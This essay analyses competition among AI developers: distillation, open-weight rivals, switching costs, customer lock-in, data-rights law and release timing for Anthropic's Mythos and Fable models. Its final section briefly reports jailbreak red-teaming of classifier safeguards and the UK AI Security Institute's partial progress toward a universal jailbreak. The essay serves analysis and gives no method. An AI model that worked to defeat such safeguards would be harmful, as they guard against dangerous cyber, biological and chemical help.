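OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no rival clearly matched it for about a year. In March 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. OpenAI regained the lead with GPT-4o that May, and in September it released o1, the first widely used model to reason at length before answering. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro topped the same ranking in March 2025. Late that year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out within a month of one another. In 2026 Anthropic's Fable models moved ahead of their rivals.

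The exact order of the leading models depends on the test, and small differences between their scores mean little. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on an index that combines many tests, with an uncertainty range from about 151.5 to 158.4. Epoch AI also found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the two years before, and different firms kept taking the lead during the faster period.

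Throughout this period ChatGPT had far more users than Claude. The web analytics firm Similarweb estimates that Claude's mobile app had only 9 million monthly users in August 2025, yet three months later Opus 4.5 was among the best models in the world. By August 2026 the app had 157 million. In this case a better model seems to have attracted the users, which fits half of the third premise. There is less evidence for the other half, that users make the model better.

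The record is a weak test of whether having more users keeps a developer ahead, though. The leading general models didn't learn continuously from their users during these years, so a large user base helped mostly by bringing in money and some material for periodic retraining. These benefits weren't enough to keep OpenAI in front. If models begin to learn continuously from their daily work, the benefit of having users could be much larger than it has been.

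Patel had noticed the same pattern in December 2025, when he wrote that the top three developers swapped places every month or so, with others not far behind. People had predicted that chat data, or training data made by a leader's own models, would give some developer a runaway advantage, but neither had. He suggested that rivals might have kept up by hiring each other's staff, hearing rumours or working out how a new product functioned. These methods can show a follower how a competitor does something, but they may not show what the competitor's model has learned from customers.

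### Training on the leader's outputs

A follower can learn from a leading model by asking it questions and training on the answers, which is called distillation. This can work better than learning by trial and error. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems on a hard mathematics exam. The same base model solved only 47% when DeepSeek trained it directly with reinforcement learning.

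OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models, but the rule is hard to enforce. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Sixteen million exchanges is a small number for the industry, since ChatGPT's users sent that many messages about every nine minutes in mid-2025.

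Distillation would remain a serious threat to a leader that pooled lessons from private sessions. In the earlier example, a developer needed ten million accounting sessions to see 100 reclassified shipments. A rival that knows such cases exist can instead invent 100 shipments, ask the leader's model how to treat them, and train on the replies. By paying for an account, the rival can get much of what the model learned from the private sessions without seeing the sessions themselves.

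The rival still has to know what to ask. It may not think of the reclassified shipments, and would then have to send a wide range of questions and hope that some touch on rare cases. The leader can also hide the model's reasoning, block suspicious accounts, or keep its best model for its own staff and trusted customers. If the lessons are stored in the importer's own notes or private weights, an outsider's account gives no access to them. Distillation therefore works much better against pooled learning than against per-customer learning.

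### Starting from an open-weight model

A company without a model of its own can download an open-weight one, though the best of these have usually been some months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in late 2025. Closed models widened their lead again in early 2026, and Chinese developers responded in July. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, on the 16th, and Alibaba previewed a model nearly as large three days later. The lag varies with the task, and models with similar scores on a public test can be further apart on long, unfamiliar jobs.

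Even a rival six months behind limits what a leader can charge for general ability, because customers can wait. It would limit the value of lessons from private sessions much less. Moonshot's published weights don't include what another developer's model learned in an accounts department, unless Moonshot distilled those lessons from a competitor. Moonshot also can't collect such lessons itself from people who run Kimi on their own machines.

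Open-weight models increase the advantage of a firm that already has users. Cursor had a huge number of programming sessions but no leading base model, so it used Kimi K2.5. An accounting software company with thousands of clients could do the same. If good base models become cheap and widely available, records of real work will be the scarce resource, and the firms that hold them may be software suppliers rather than the developers with the most popular chatbots.

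### Buying practice and hiring people

Developers that lack the right sessions can pay for substitutes. Patel describes a whole supply chain of companies that build simulated tasks, for example to teach models to navigate a website or to build a financial model in Excel. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, reported that large gains were coming from putting more computing power into training on such tasks. (This is Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, and not the podcaster.)

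Ten thousand accounting cases, at five hours each and $100 an hour, would cost $5 million, which is small by the standards of the industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from Anthropic's stock market filing that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. A developer with that much money could afford the years of losses that a newcomer must bear in Hagiu and Wright's model, though most start-ups couldn't.

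But a firm that pays experts to write cases gets only the ones they think of. An accountant can write a good freight invoice and may remember a customs dispute from ten years ago, but she can't reproduce a rule that a port introduced last month. Patel also cites an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord suggesting that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more total computing power to give a boost like the one from one GPT generation to the next. If that estimate is anywhere near right, simulated tasks will also have steeply diminishing returns.

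Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, it is pointless to spend billions teaching them each piece of software beforehand, and if they won't, AI that can do whole jobs isn't close. He allows that some skills, such as using a browser, are worth teaching once in training. If he is right, bought practice is probably most useful as a substitute for learning from deployment while that learning is poor, and loses value as that learning improves. But a follower may still need bought practice to win its first customers in a field, even if it later learns everything else from them.

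A rival can learn a developer's methods by hiring its staff. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. An engineer who changes employers may know how her old employer filtered sessions, which rewards failed and how often it updated the weights. This could save her new employer a year of mistakes. She can't bring the ten million sessions, and taking even a small part of them would probably break the law. Hiring can therefore let a rival catch up in how to learn from customers, but its model will still lack what the other developer's model has already learned from them.

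### Better algorithms instead of more users

Developers also compete by getting more out of the same computing power and data. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures on the company's models that developers usually keep secret. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

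Kaplan's figures also show how much a model can improve after pre-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text at the end of pre-training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better than o3 at predicting text but scored lower, 137 to 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. The comparisons are rough because the companies measured prediction on different texts and Anthropic didn't test every model under the same conditions.

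Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov points out in the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that they may have used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Even so, the figures are some evidence against the view that users decide who leads, because Anthropic reached the front with a fraction of ChatGPT's users and, for many of its models, less computing power than outsiders had assumed.

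*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer whose methods are six months behind a rival's needs about 2.4 times as much computing power to match it. The same arithmetic can be used to roughly estimate the value of a lead in users. If methods for learning from sessions improved equally fast, each year a model would need a sixth as many sessions to learn the same lesson, and a tenfold lead in use would be worth about 15 months of progress in methods. Nobody has measured how fast these methods improve, and it could be much slower.

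The calculation also assumes that the follower keeps its better method to itself. If both developers adopt a method that doubles what a model learns from each session, the leader still learns from ten times as much effective experience. Because rivals copy methods quickly, as Patel observes, a clever method won't keep a developer ahead for long or permanently make up for a follower's lack of users.

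Smaller rivals may not be able to use the best methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses techniques that help more as training runs grow. In its invented example, one technique multiplies the efficiency of a small run by 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by four. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can all afford runs large enough to benefit, so such techniques would do little to separate them but would widen their lead over a start-up.

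### Models that work for their own developers

A developer can also use its models for its own research, which needs no customers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, since an engineer can write a lot of it and learn nothing. The evaluation organisation METR tried to measure progress rather than code output, with access to Anthropic's internal evidence.

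*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises a study's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason they were still improving at that pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, estimates that AI must be making researchers about ten times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments, so researchers' output has to rise much more than twofold to double the overall speed.

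Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less of the acceleration to AI than METR does. In his formula, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, so ten times the labour with the same computing power makes research about 3.5 times as fast. But a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and doubling it makes research another 1.37 times as fast. Once he accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to under half.

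A better model speeds up research, which produces a better model, whether or not the public has access to it. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that this feedback loop is the core of the company's business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic doesn't think customers' sessions will decide who wins.

The loop would help less if the most valuable lessons were in private sessions. AI researchers could invent methods that need fewer examples and build better simulations, but research inside a data centre wouldn't reveal how a particular port treats reclassified furniture. Patel was also sceptical in December 2025 that models without a child's basic ability to learn could discover how to give models that ability. METR's findings weaken his case, since such models now seem to speed up research considerably, but they haven't yet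 produced a publicly available general model that learns on the job as a person does.

Research advances can leak, and Anthropic is trying to prevent this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy might slow the copying that has kept the leading developers close together.

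### Whether Patel's two views fit together

Patel's August 2026 prediction of accelerating returns seems to contradict what he wrote the previous December. Part of the difference is timing, since the earlier essay describes a gradual transition and the later one describes what happens once continual learning works well. Someone could believe both without contradiction and expect several years of close competition before one developer pulls ahead.

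Patel's two essays also concern different things that a rival might copy. His December explanation of why leads disappear applies to methods for learning, while his August argument is about the lessons themselves. A competitor can see that an assistant remembers corrections, guess how, and build the same feature within months, but it will still start with no corrections. This is the best argument that earlier experience with chatbots is a poor guide to the future. The argument is weaker for pooled learning, where distillation can recover many of the lessons, than for per-customer learning.

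His views on diminishing returns are harder to reconcile. If the thousandth agent in a job learns less than the first, a lead in usage brings smaller and smaller absolute improvements. Returns would accelerate only if the leader kept finding new work where no one has learned much yet. Patel hints at this in August when he says people will give the best model more complicated work. But he doesn't explain why that would outweigh the diminishing returns he expected in December, and he doesn't estimate the size of either effect.

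Patel also predicted in August that AI models will become more varied, which would make a single winner less likely. Today's models are trained on much the same data, but future ones would learn from different customers. A model that had been used in hospitals for two years would be better at hospital work, while a rival's might be better at shipping. Each developer's lead would then reinforce itself mainly in the fields where it already had customers. The furniture importer would choose the model that had worked for other importers, even if a different one had a billion more users.

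## Switching costs and customer lock-in

Once the furniture importer has chosen an assistant, it may find the assistant hard to leave. This is the fourth premise of the argument. A locked-in customer stays because switching would cost more than a better product is worth, so lock-in doesn't require any developer to be ahead. The importer could be locked in to the worse of two assistants, even in a market that five developers share equally. Lock-in differs from a quality lead, which keeps customers because the product is the best available, and from tipping, in which new customers choose the leader because of the customers it already has.

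Lock-in is hard to see while a customer's supplier has the best product, because the customer would stay anyway. The test is whether customers switch after a rival releases something better or cheaper.

### Low prices first, high prices later

In their 2007 review of research on switching costs, the economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer call the typical pattern of prices "bargains-then-ripoffs". Suppose two developers offer equally good assistants that cost $1,000 a year to run, and the importer needs one for two years. After a year, the assistant has learned the business. A replacement would make 90 more mistakes while it learned, and the bookkeeper would need ten minutes to correct each one, or 15 hours in total. If her time costs $40 an hour, switching costs the importer $600.

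In the second year, the rival can't charge less than $1,000 without losing money, so the importer's supplier can charge almost $1,600 and still keep the importer as a customer. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, that extra $600 is worth $540 at the start. Both developers want that extra money, so they bid the first year's price down to $460.

The importer pays $460 in the first year and $1,600 in the second, a total of $1,900 in today's money. It would have paid the same if switching were free and the assistant cost $1,000 in both years. Switching costs therefore don't have to leave customers worse off if developers compete hard enough for them at the start. But with a switching cost of $2,000, the developers would have to pay the importer $800 to take the assistant. Few companies would do that, because people would sign up just for the money. If the first price stops at zero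 instead, the developer that wins the importer keeps the $800.

Suppose the switching cost is again $600, and just before the second year the rival releases a model worth $400 more to the importer. The importer stays, because switching would gain it $400 and cost it $600. Its supplier can charge up to $1,200 for the worse assistant, $200 more than the assistant costs to run. If the importer expected to need an assistant for three more years, switching would be worthwhile unless the supplier cut its price.

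In AI, however, a model seldom keeps its lead for three years. Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Colander*, puts the average lead at about 41 days. An advantage of $400 a year is worth only $45 over 41 days, so a switching cost of $50 would stop a customer from following each new leader. Customers who do follow the leader must have very low switching costs.

Lock-in can also help smaller developers survive. A developer with many captive customers earns more by charging high prices, but if it has to charge everyone the same price, new customers go to its cheaper rivals. Farrell and Klemperer note that switching costs can therefore encourage small firms to enter, although they make it harder for a newcomer to gain a large market share quickly.

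### Replacing an assistant that knows the business

Patel thinks that switching between AI models currently costs nothing. He can start a software project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Anthropic's Claude Code. Once models improve from session to session, he expects switching to be like firing an employee who has months of context. AI developers could then demand "pretty hefty margins". Amodei had told him that AI companies could earn high margins on similar services, as cloud providers do. Patel replies that cloud margins are high because moving between clouds is slow and expensive, and he expects continual learning to give AI developers the same protection.

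The comparison with an employee understates the developer's bargaining power. A bookkeeper who has become indispensable can ask for a raise, but she also loses if she leaves, because much of what she knows about the firm is useless elsewhere. A developer with a million customers loses almost nothing when one of them leaves.

The comparison overstates the customer's problem in other ways. A new assistant can read a year of correspondence in minutes. The importer can also run the old and new assistants on the same invoices for a month and compare their work, whereas few small firms would hire two bookkeepers for one job.

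Patel expects businesses to see the danger and try to avoid it. He thinks developers will offer discounts in exchange for training rights. These discounts would be the bargain in Farrell and Klemperer's pattern, with the customer giving data as well as money. Accepting a discount wouldn't by itself lock a customer in, because pooled learning gives it no reason to stay, but the private improvement that comes with the deal would. He also thinks developers might withhold their best models from customers who refuse, which would work only if those customers had no comparable supplier.

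### Who could afford a private copy

How hard it is for a customer to switch assistants would depend partly on where the developer stores what the assistant has learned. The storage method will vary with the customer's size, because a private copy of the weights is economical only if it produces many responses at once. Patel puts the number at 2,400 for DeepSeek V3. On that figure, a company that needed 240 responses at a time would pay roughly ten times as much per response for its own copy as for a shared one. To reach 2,400, it might need 24,000 employees who each kept an agent busy for a tenth of the day. Patel concludes that the economics of personalised weights "strongly favor big organizations".

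If he is right, the largest companies will gain the most from continual learning and find it hardest to switch providers. But they are also in the best position to negotiate. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The furniture importer lacks that bargaining power, but its assistant's knowledge would probably be in notes, which are easier to move.

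As Patel acknowledges, the argument applies only if what a model learns from a company has to be stored in a separate full set of weights. Small add-ons avoid this problem because thousands of customers can share one model, each with its own add-on. A customer's size will matter less as add-ons improve.

### How customers behaved in 2026

Some of the best evidence on switching comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to US businesses and can see which AI suppliers they pay. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*, about 32% of these businesses paid OpenAI in April 2025, and under 8% paid Anthropic. A year later, 34.4% paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI. Ramp (2026) also found that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier.

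The change in market share overstates how many customers switched. OpenAI's share was about the same in both Aprils, so much of Anthropic's growth may have come from first-time buyers and from firms that added a second supplier. VentureBeat reported that by February 2026 Anthropic was winning about 70% of first-time buyers who chose between it and OpenAI. When a market is growing this fast, a newcomer can overtake the leader even if every existing customer is locked in.

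The number of businesses that use both Anthropic and OpenAI is stronger evidence against lock-in. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that in October 44.8% of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, while only 56.8% paid any AI supplier, so at least 28.6% paid both. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian had earlier reported an overlap of 16%, up from 8% the year before. He suggested that different teams might prefer different models, or that firms might be trying out a second supplier before settling on one. If most firms were about to settle, the overlap should have begun to shrink, but so far it has grown.

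Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that Ramp's data cover more than 70,000 organisations, many of them technology firms, but leave out large corporations that use other payment systems. The data also can't show whether a firm relies on a supplier or is merely trying it. Kitson still concludes that companies regularly change suppliers when new models come out.

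Ordinary software could lock customers in before continual learning does. A company with many agents needs a layer of software that decides which agents run, what they may access and what happens when one fails. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey of 169 organisations in August. About a quarter expected a model provider to run this layer for them by the end of the year. When asked what worried them about that, 28% chose inflexibility across models and tools, and 16% chose lock-in, which is much the same worry. The respondents volunteered, and the most popular platform changed from month to month as the sample changed.

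Prices so far don't suggest that developers are exploiting captive customers. Kharazian found that the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in a month. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, reports Anthropic's estimate that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A developer whose customers couldn't leave would have less reason to make such cuts. But low prices also fit the bargain stage of Farrell and Klemperer's pattern. Clearer evidence of lock-in would be a developer charging established customers more than new ones for the same service.

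This evidence supports Patel's view that switching is easy now. It is much less relevant to his forecast, because today's assistants learn little on the job. Once they learn more, dividing work between two suppliers will make each assistant less accurate, since each will learn from only some of the corrections. A business could still give a second assistant a tenth of its work as insurance. Under the power law used earlier, that assistant would make about 26% more errors than the main one, which would be tolerable in an emergency. Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, reports that some companies considered using more suppliers after the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable 5 models.

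### Anthropic's figures on its customers

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public, includes a supplier's data on customer commitments. According to Fried, many of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use and make no commitment beyond a year. Sacra puts usage-based payments at 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future service, less than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of almost $17 billion.

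Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud marketplaces. A customer that buys Claude this way can often choose a rival model from the same catalogue and pay for it on the same bill, which makes switching easier.

Anthropic's high net revenue retention does not show that its customers would have found it hard to leave, though it seems to. The figure was about 900%, and PitchBook (2026) had conservatively estimated 140% before the filing became public. Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same customers spent a year earlier, so it combines loyalty with growth. If ten customers each paid $100 last year, nine have left and the tenth now pays $9,000, net revenue retention is 900%. Anthropic's figure shows that its remaining customers wanted far more of its product.

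Tunguz, who invests in software companies, says that AI companies keep customers better than mobile games do but worse than social networks do. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says that one of Anthropic's remaining hurdles is integrating itself so deeply into its clients that switching becomes almost impossible.

Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47% over the summer. Mowshowitz attributes the weaker quarter partly to models that users disliked, to Fable's data retention rules and to OpenAI's impressive Astra. If he is right, customers were comparing suppliers and buying accordingly.

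Customers also have an occasion to switch when a developer retires an old model. Rijo points out that Anthropic warns investors about this risk, because customers build their work around particular models. A customer that has to retest its work on the replacement can test a rival's model at the same time with little extra effort. A continually learning model might never be retired, so its customers would have fewer occasions to consider rivals.

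### Nadella's warning about paying twice

In July 2026, Microsoft's Satya Nadella published an essay on what he calls the Reverse Information Paradox. The economist Kenneth Arrow had observed that people who sell information may have to reveal it to show what it's worth, and then the buyer no longer needs to pay. Nadella argues that with AI the buyer has to reveal information instead, because a company can't get useful work from a model without sharing what it knows. The company therefore gives up knowledge as well as money. poppastring's *Reverse Information Paradox by Satya Nadella* reproduces a passage that contrasts this with older software such as Word, where Microsoft learned nothing about the contracts that buyers wrote.

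Nadella thinks most of the knowledge escapes through what he calls "exhaust", which includes prompts, records of the tools that agents use and, above all, users' corrections. The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* quotes his description of it leaking "trace by trace, correction by correction, eval by eval". (An eval is a test of how well a model does a task.)

Nadella says customers give AI developers knowledge as well as money, and pooled learning could pass that knowledge on to the customers' competitors. For most business customers, this is still a risk and not an established fact, because their contracts limit training on their data. Keeping the knowledge in a private memory doesn't help competitors, but it makes switching developers harder if the customer can't copy that memory.

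Nadella's remedy deals with both problems. In a June post, he urged every company to build a "learning loop", a system around the model that lets the company own what it gains from using AI. The system includes the company's data, tests and workflows, and a record of which answers worked. In July he added a "trust boundary" that none of this should cross without consent, and software that can direct work to any developer's model. The importer would keep each invoice in its own database, along with the assistant's first attempt and the bookkeeper's correction. A new assistant could study these records before it started, and might make 20 extra mistakes instead of 90. The cost of switching would then fall from $600 to about $130.

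Javaid Sofi, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket, objects that the remedy would move the dependence elsewhere. When companies can easily swap models, models become cheaper, and more of the money goes to whoever sells the computing and storage around them. Microsoft sells both through its cloud service, Azure. Sofi compares this with the early PC market, where Microsoft licensed its operating system, MS-DOS, to every PC maker that wanted it. The PC makers drove down each other's prices, and Microsoft kept the profitable part of the business.

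Azure's catalogue offers more than 11,000 models, but customers use Microsoft's tools and billing whichever one they pick. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about 63% of the cloud market. After a two-year investigation, Britain's competition regulator found that technical barriers, software licences and fees for moving data out lock customers into their cloud providers.

Sofi still thinks companies should take Nadella's advice and also avoid depending on one cloud. How much the objection matters depends on the customer. The importer's corrected invoices would fit on a laptop, so they would be easy to move, but a bank that has built thousands of agents and its own training system inside Azure would have a lot to rebuild if it switched.

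### When the supplier becomes a competitor

A developer that learns a customer's business might also enter it. *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026) describes how a developer could gather information from its customers' use of AI and use it to build competing products. Its models would also improve, which would widen the gap with open-weight alternatives and make customers more dependent. Dinneen and Vagle think software, law and finance firms are especially exposed, because what they type into an assistant is close to what they sell. They don't know whether any developer is doing this, but they argue that continual learning would make it harder to detect, because a model could learn from sessions as they happened and the developer wouldn't need to keep a copy.

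According to Sacra, Forbes reported in November 2026 that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal. If a year of Spellbook's experience had been in weights that only Anthropic could run, it would have had to either keep paying a competitor or start again with another developer's model. A developer can see that lawyers review contracts without reading Spellbook's sessions, so Anthropic's entry isn't evidence that it learned from them.

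Dinneen and Vagle's main example of a developer imposing its own terms is Claude Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't offer the model to organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer doesn't store their sessions. Anthropic says it needs to retain the data for safety work and doesn't train models on it. Dinneen and Vagle argue that the case still shows how a developer with an unrivalled model can change the rules on data. They add that developers can usually amend their terms without a customer's agreement.

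The condition, under which Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days, also hurt Anthropic. Kitson reports that Kharazian suggested Fable struggled because of its high cost and its data rules. Anthropic's model was good enough that the company could impose the condition, but some customers still refused it. More might have accepted it if they had had fewer good alternatives.

Customers can try to protect themselves by contract. OpenAI promises not to use business customers' content to "develop or improve" its services without permission, and Anthropic promises not to train models on that content. Dinneen and Vagle find gaps in both promises. If a developer noticed that thousands of importers were correcting the same freight error, it might write a test for that error without training on any importer's invoices. The contracts don't clearly forbid this. Dinneen and Vagle propose that contracts list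 what a developer may do with the data and forbid everything else.

Trade secret law protects specific secrets, but much of the importer's know-how is ordinary facts that are valuable only when combined. A court would also be unlikely to order a developer to destroy an entire model just because it contains one customer's secret.

US competition law offers little help at either stage. The Sherman Act, the main US law against monopolies, targets the exclusion of rivals, not the exploitation of customers, so it generally doesn't apply when a developer requires customers to hand over data in return for access. When the developer later enters a customer's market, courts will usually see that as more competition. European law can treat exploitation as an offence in itself. Amazon, for example, promised the European Commission that it would stop using independent sellers' private data to compete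 with them. But such cases can take years, and Dinneen and Vagle note that the Commission left AI services off the Digital Markets Act's list of regulated platforms.

They suggest that governments could allow companies to tell one another what data protections they have negotiated, require outside audits of training data, and forbid developers to use customers' information without consent. US telephone companies already face a similar rule about what they learn from carrying calls. These measures would make AI suppliers safer to use but wouldn't make it easier for customers to switch between them.

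### Taking notes and records to a new supplier

Notes are the easiest kind of learning to move. Anthropic lets people export Claude's memories of them and bring in memories from other chatbots, partly by asking the old assistant to write down what it has stored about them. The importer's new assistant could read the rule about duplicate invoices on its first day. Some notes would need rewriting, because models respond differently to the same instructions and notes may refer to tools that the new supplier doesn't offer.

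A customer can make switching less risky by testing new assistants on its own work. The importer could keep 500 old invoices with the correct treatment of each, including the 40 strangest, and have any candidate process them. Without such a test, it might stay with an inferior assistant because it couldn't tell how badly a replacement would perform at first. The new assistant would still need to learn how to handle the invoices it got wrong, but the importer would know which ones those were.

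The European Union's Data Act requires cloud providers to help customers move and to remove technical and contractual obstacles. From January 2027 it will also ban charges for taking data out, as Sofi reports. Customers can export what they put into a service, what they get out of it, and the data their use generates, but not the provider's trade secrets or intellectual property. These rules would probably cover an AI assistant sold as an online service. The importer could then export its invoices and corrections, but a developer could argue that weights trained on them are excluded because the weights reveal how its model works.

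### Whether skill in weights can be exported

Even if the law entitled the importer to its weights, they might be useless elsewhere. An add-on adjusts specific connections in one model, so it would not work on a model with different connections. A full private copy would run on another company's machines, but it would contain the developer's entire model, which no leading developer would hand over.

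Open-weight models are the exception. If the importer's add-on was made for Moonshot's Kimi K3, the importer can take it to any company that hosts the model and will run the add-on. This removes the lock-in to a host, but the importer is still tied to Kimi K3 and would have to decide whether to switch when a better model came out.

Developers will have the same problem with their own upgrades. When a developer replaces its base model, its customers' add-ons no longer work, and the developer has to transfer what the old model learned to the new one. It could train the new model on stored sessions or on the old model's outputs. In principle, either method would also work with a rival's model.

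Training the new model on the old one's answers is called distillation. The importer is in a better position to do this than a rival developer copying the model from outside, because it has every invoice the old assistant processed, including the unusual ones, and can have the old assistant process them again while the new one learns from its answers. But developers' rules against using outputs to build competing models could prohibit this. The Next Web reports Nadella's complaint that AI companies claim the right to train on the public web while denying customers the same freedom with models' outputs. A regulator that wanted to reduce lock-in could let customers use the outputs they had paid for to train their own replacement assistants.

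A customer that has records of its sessions can train a replacement assistant on them without the old supplier's cooperation. If future models can learn from a year of sessions in an afternoon, the dismissed employee in Patel's example becomes much easier to replace. Better continual learning could therefore increase lock-in by making assistants more valuable to keep, but also reduce it by letting their replacements learn faster.

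Records can't replace all of the old assistant's experience, though. They show how a difficult supplier responded to that assistant's messages, but not how it would respond to different ones, so a new assistant may still need practice negotiating. The records are also less useful if the developer hides the model's reasoning, because the new assistant can see what the old one did but has to work out why.

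## Pressure to release sooner, and safety checks on a model that keeps changing

The fifth premise of the argument is that a developer whose model learns from customers, and then becomes hard for them to leave, has good reason to reach those customers before its rivals do. Patel's example is Mythos, a class of models that Anthropic began using internally in February 2026 and released to the public in June. Patel argues that with continual learning, a gap like that would mean giving up four months of learning from deployment. A competitor could release a worse model immediately, and that model might become the better one after four months of real work.

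### What a month of delay would cost

Suppose the leader is L months of research progress ahead of its rival, and both developers continue their research at the same pace. Each month of use also improves the rival's released model by as much as g months of research would. The leader's unreleased model gains nothing from customer use. If the leader delays release by m months, it falls behind when m × g is greater than L. With a two-month lead and a g of 0.4, a four-month delay reduces the lead by 1.6 months, so the leader is still slightly ahead. In a six-month delay, the rival gains 2.4 months and overtakes the leader.

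Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, gives a rough idea of L. The company expected many other developers to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. For a four-month delay to cancel a six-month lead, g would have to be above 1.5, meaning that deployment would have to improve a model more than one and a half times as fast as everything else its developer did. Nothing Cursor has published suggests that a model learns that fast from deployment.

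But Anthropic's nearest rival was probably closer than that, and most leads are much shorter. Tunguz put the average at 41 days. A four-month delay would cancel a lead of that length if g were above 0.34, meaning that a month of use improved a model more than about ten days of research would. The pressure to release early is therefore strongest between developers who are nearly level.

Much of the loss may also be temporary. Suppose errors fall with use according to the earlier power law, and both models get the same amount of use each month. If the rival released its model four months before the leader, the extra use cuts the rival's errors by 15% when the leader's model has been out for one month, but by only 3% when the leader's model has been out for a year.

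If the model learns separately for each customer, the leader loses customers rather than lessons. Suppose 10,000 small importers sign up with the rival during the four months, and each faces the $600 switching cost from the earlier example. The leader could win them all back with about $6 million in discounts, a trivial amount for a company with Anthropic's funds. Large businesses with years of work in a rival's assistant would cost far more to win back.

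Delaying a release puts a developer at a disadvantage only if its rival doesn't wait too. If both hold their models back for the same four months of testing, neither gains on the other. An industry-wide testing requirement would remove most of the pressure to release sooner, although developers it didn't cover could still gain ground.

### Why Mythos took until June

Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview, the first of these models, internally on 24 February, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). It had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, a precaution it had never taken before an internal deployment. On 7 April it announced that it was giving the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. It added about 150 more in early June, and on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5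 to the public, 105 days after internal use of Mythos Preview began.

Patel's dates are right, but he writes that Anthropic shipped "this model" in June, while Anthropic describes the June release as a new model. Willison quotes the company's April statement that it didn't plan to make the Preview generally available. Anthropic therefore spent part of the gap producing a different model, rather than just holding back a finished one.

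Anthropic said it held back the Preview mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It added that its scaling policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, hadn't required the restriction. On 2 June it wrote that the necessary safeguards had to be strong and precise, and that no developer it knew of had them yet.

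A week later Anthropic released Fable 5. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dianne Na Penn, a product head at the company, as saying the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the guardrails. The new safeguards were strong but not very precise. Separate AI systems look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers them instead. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards generally, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

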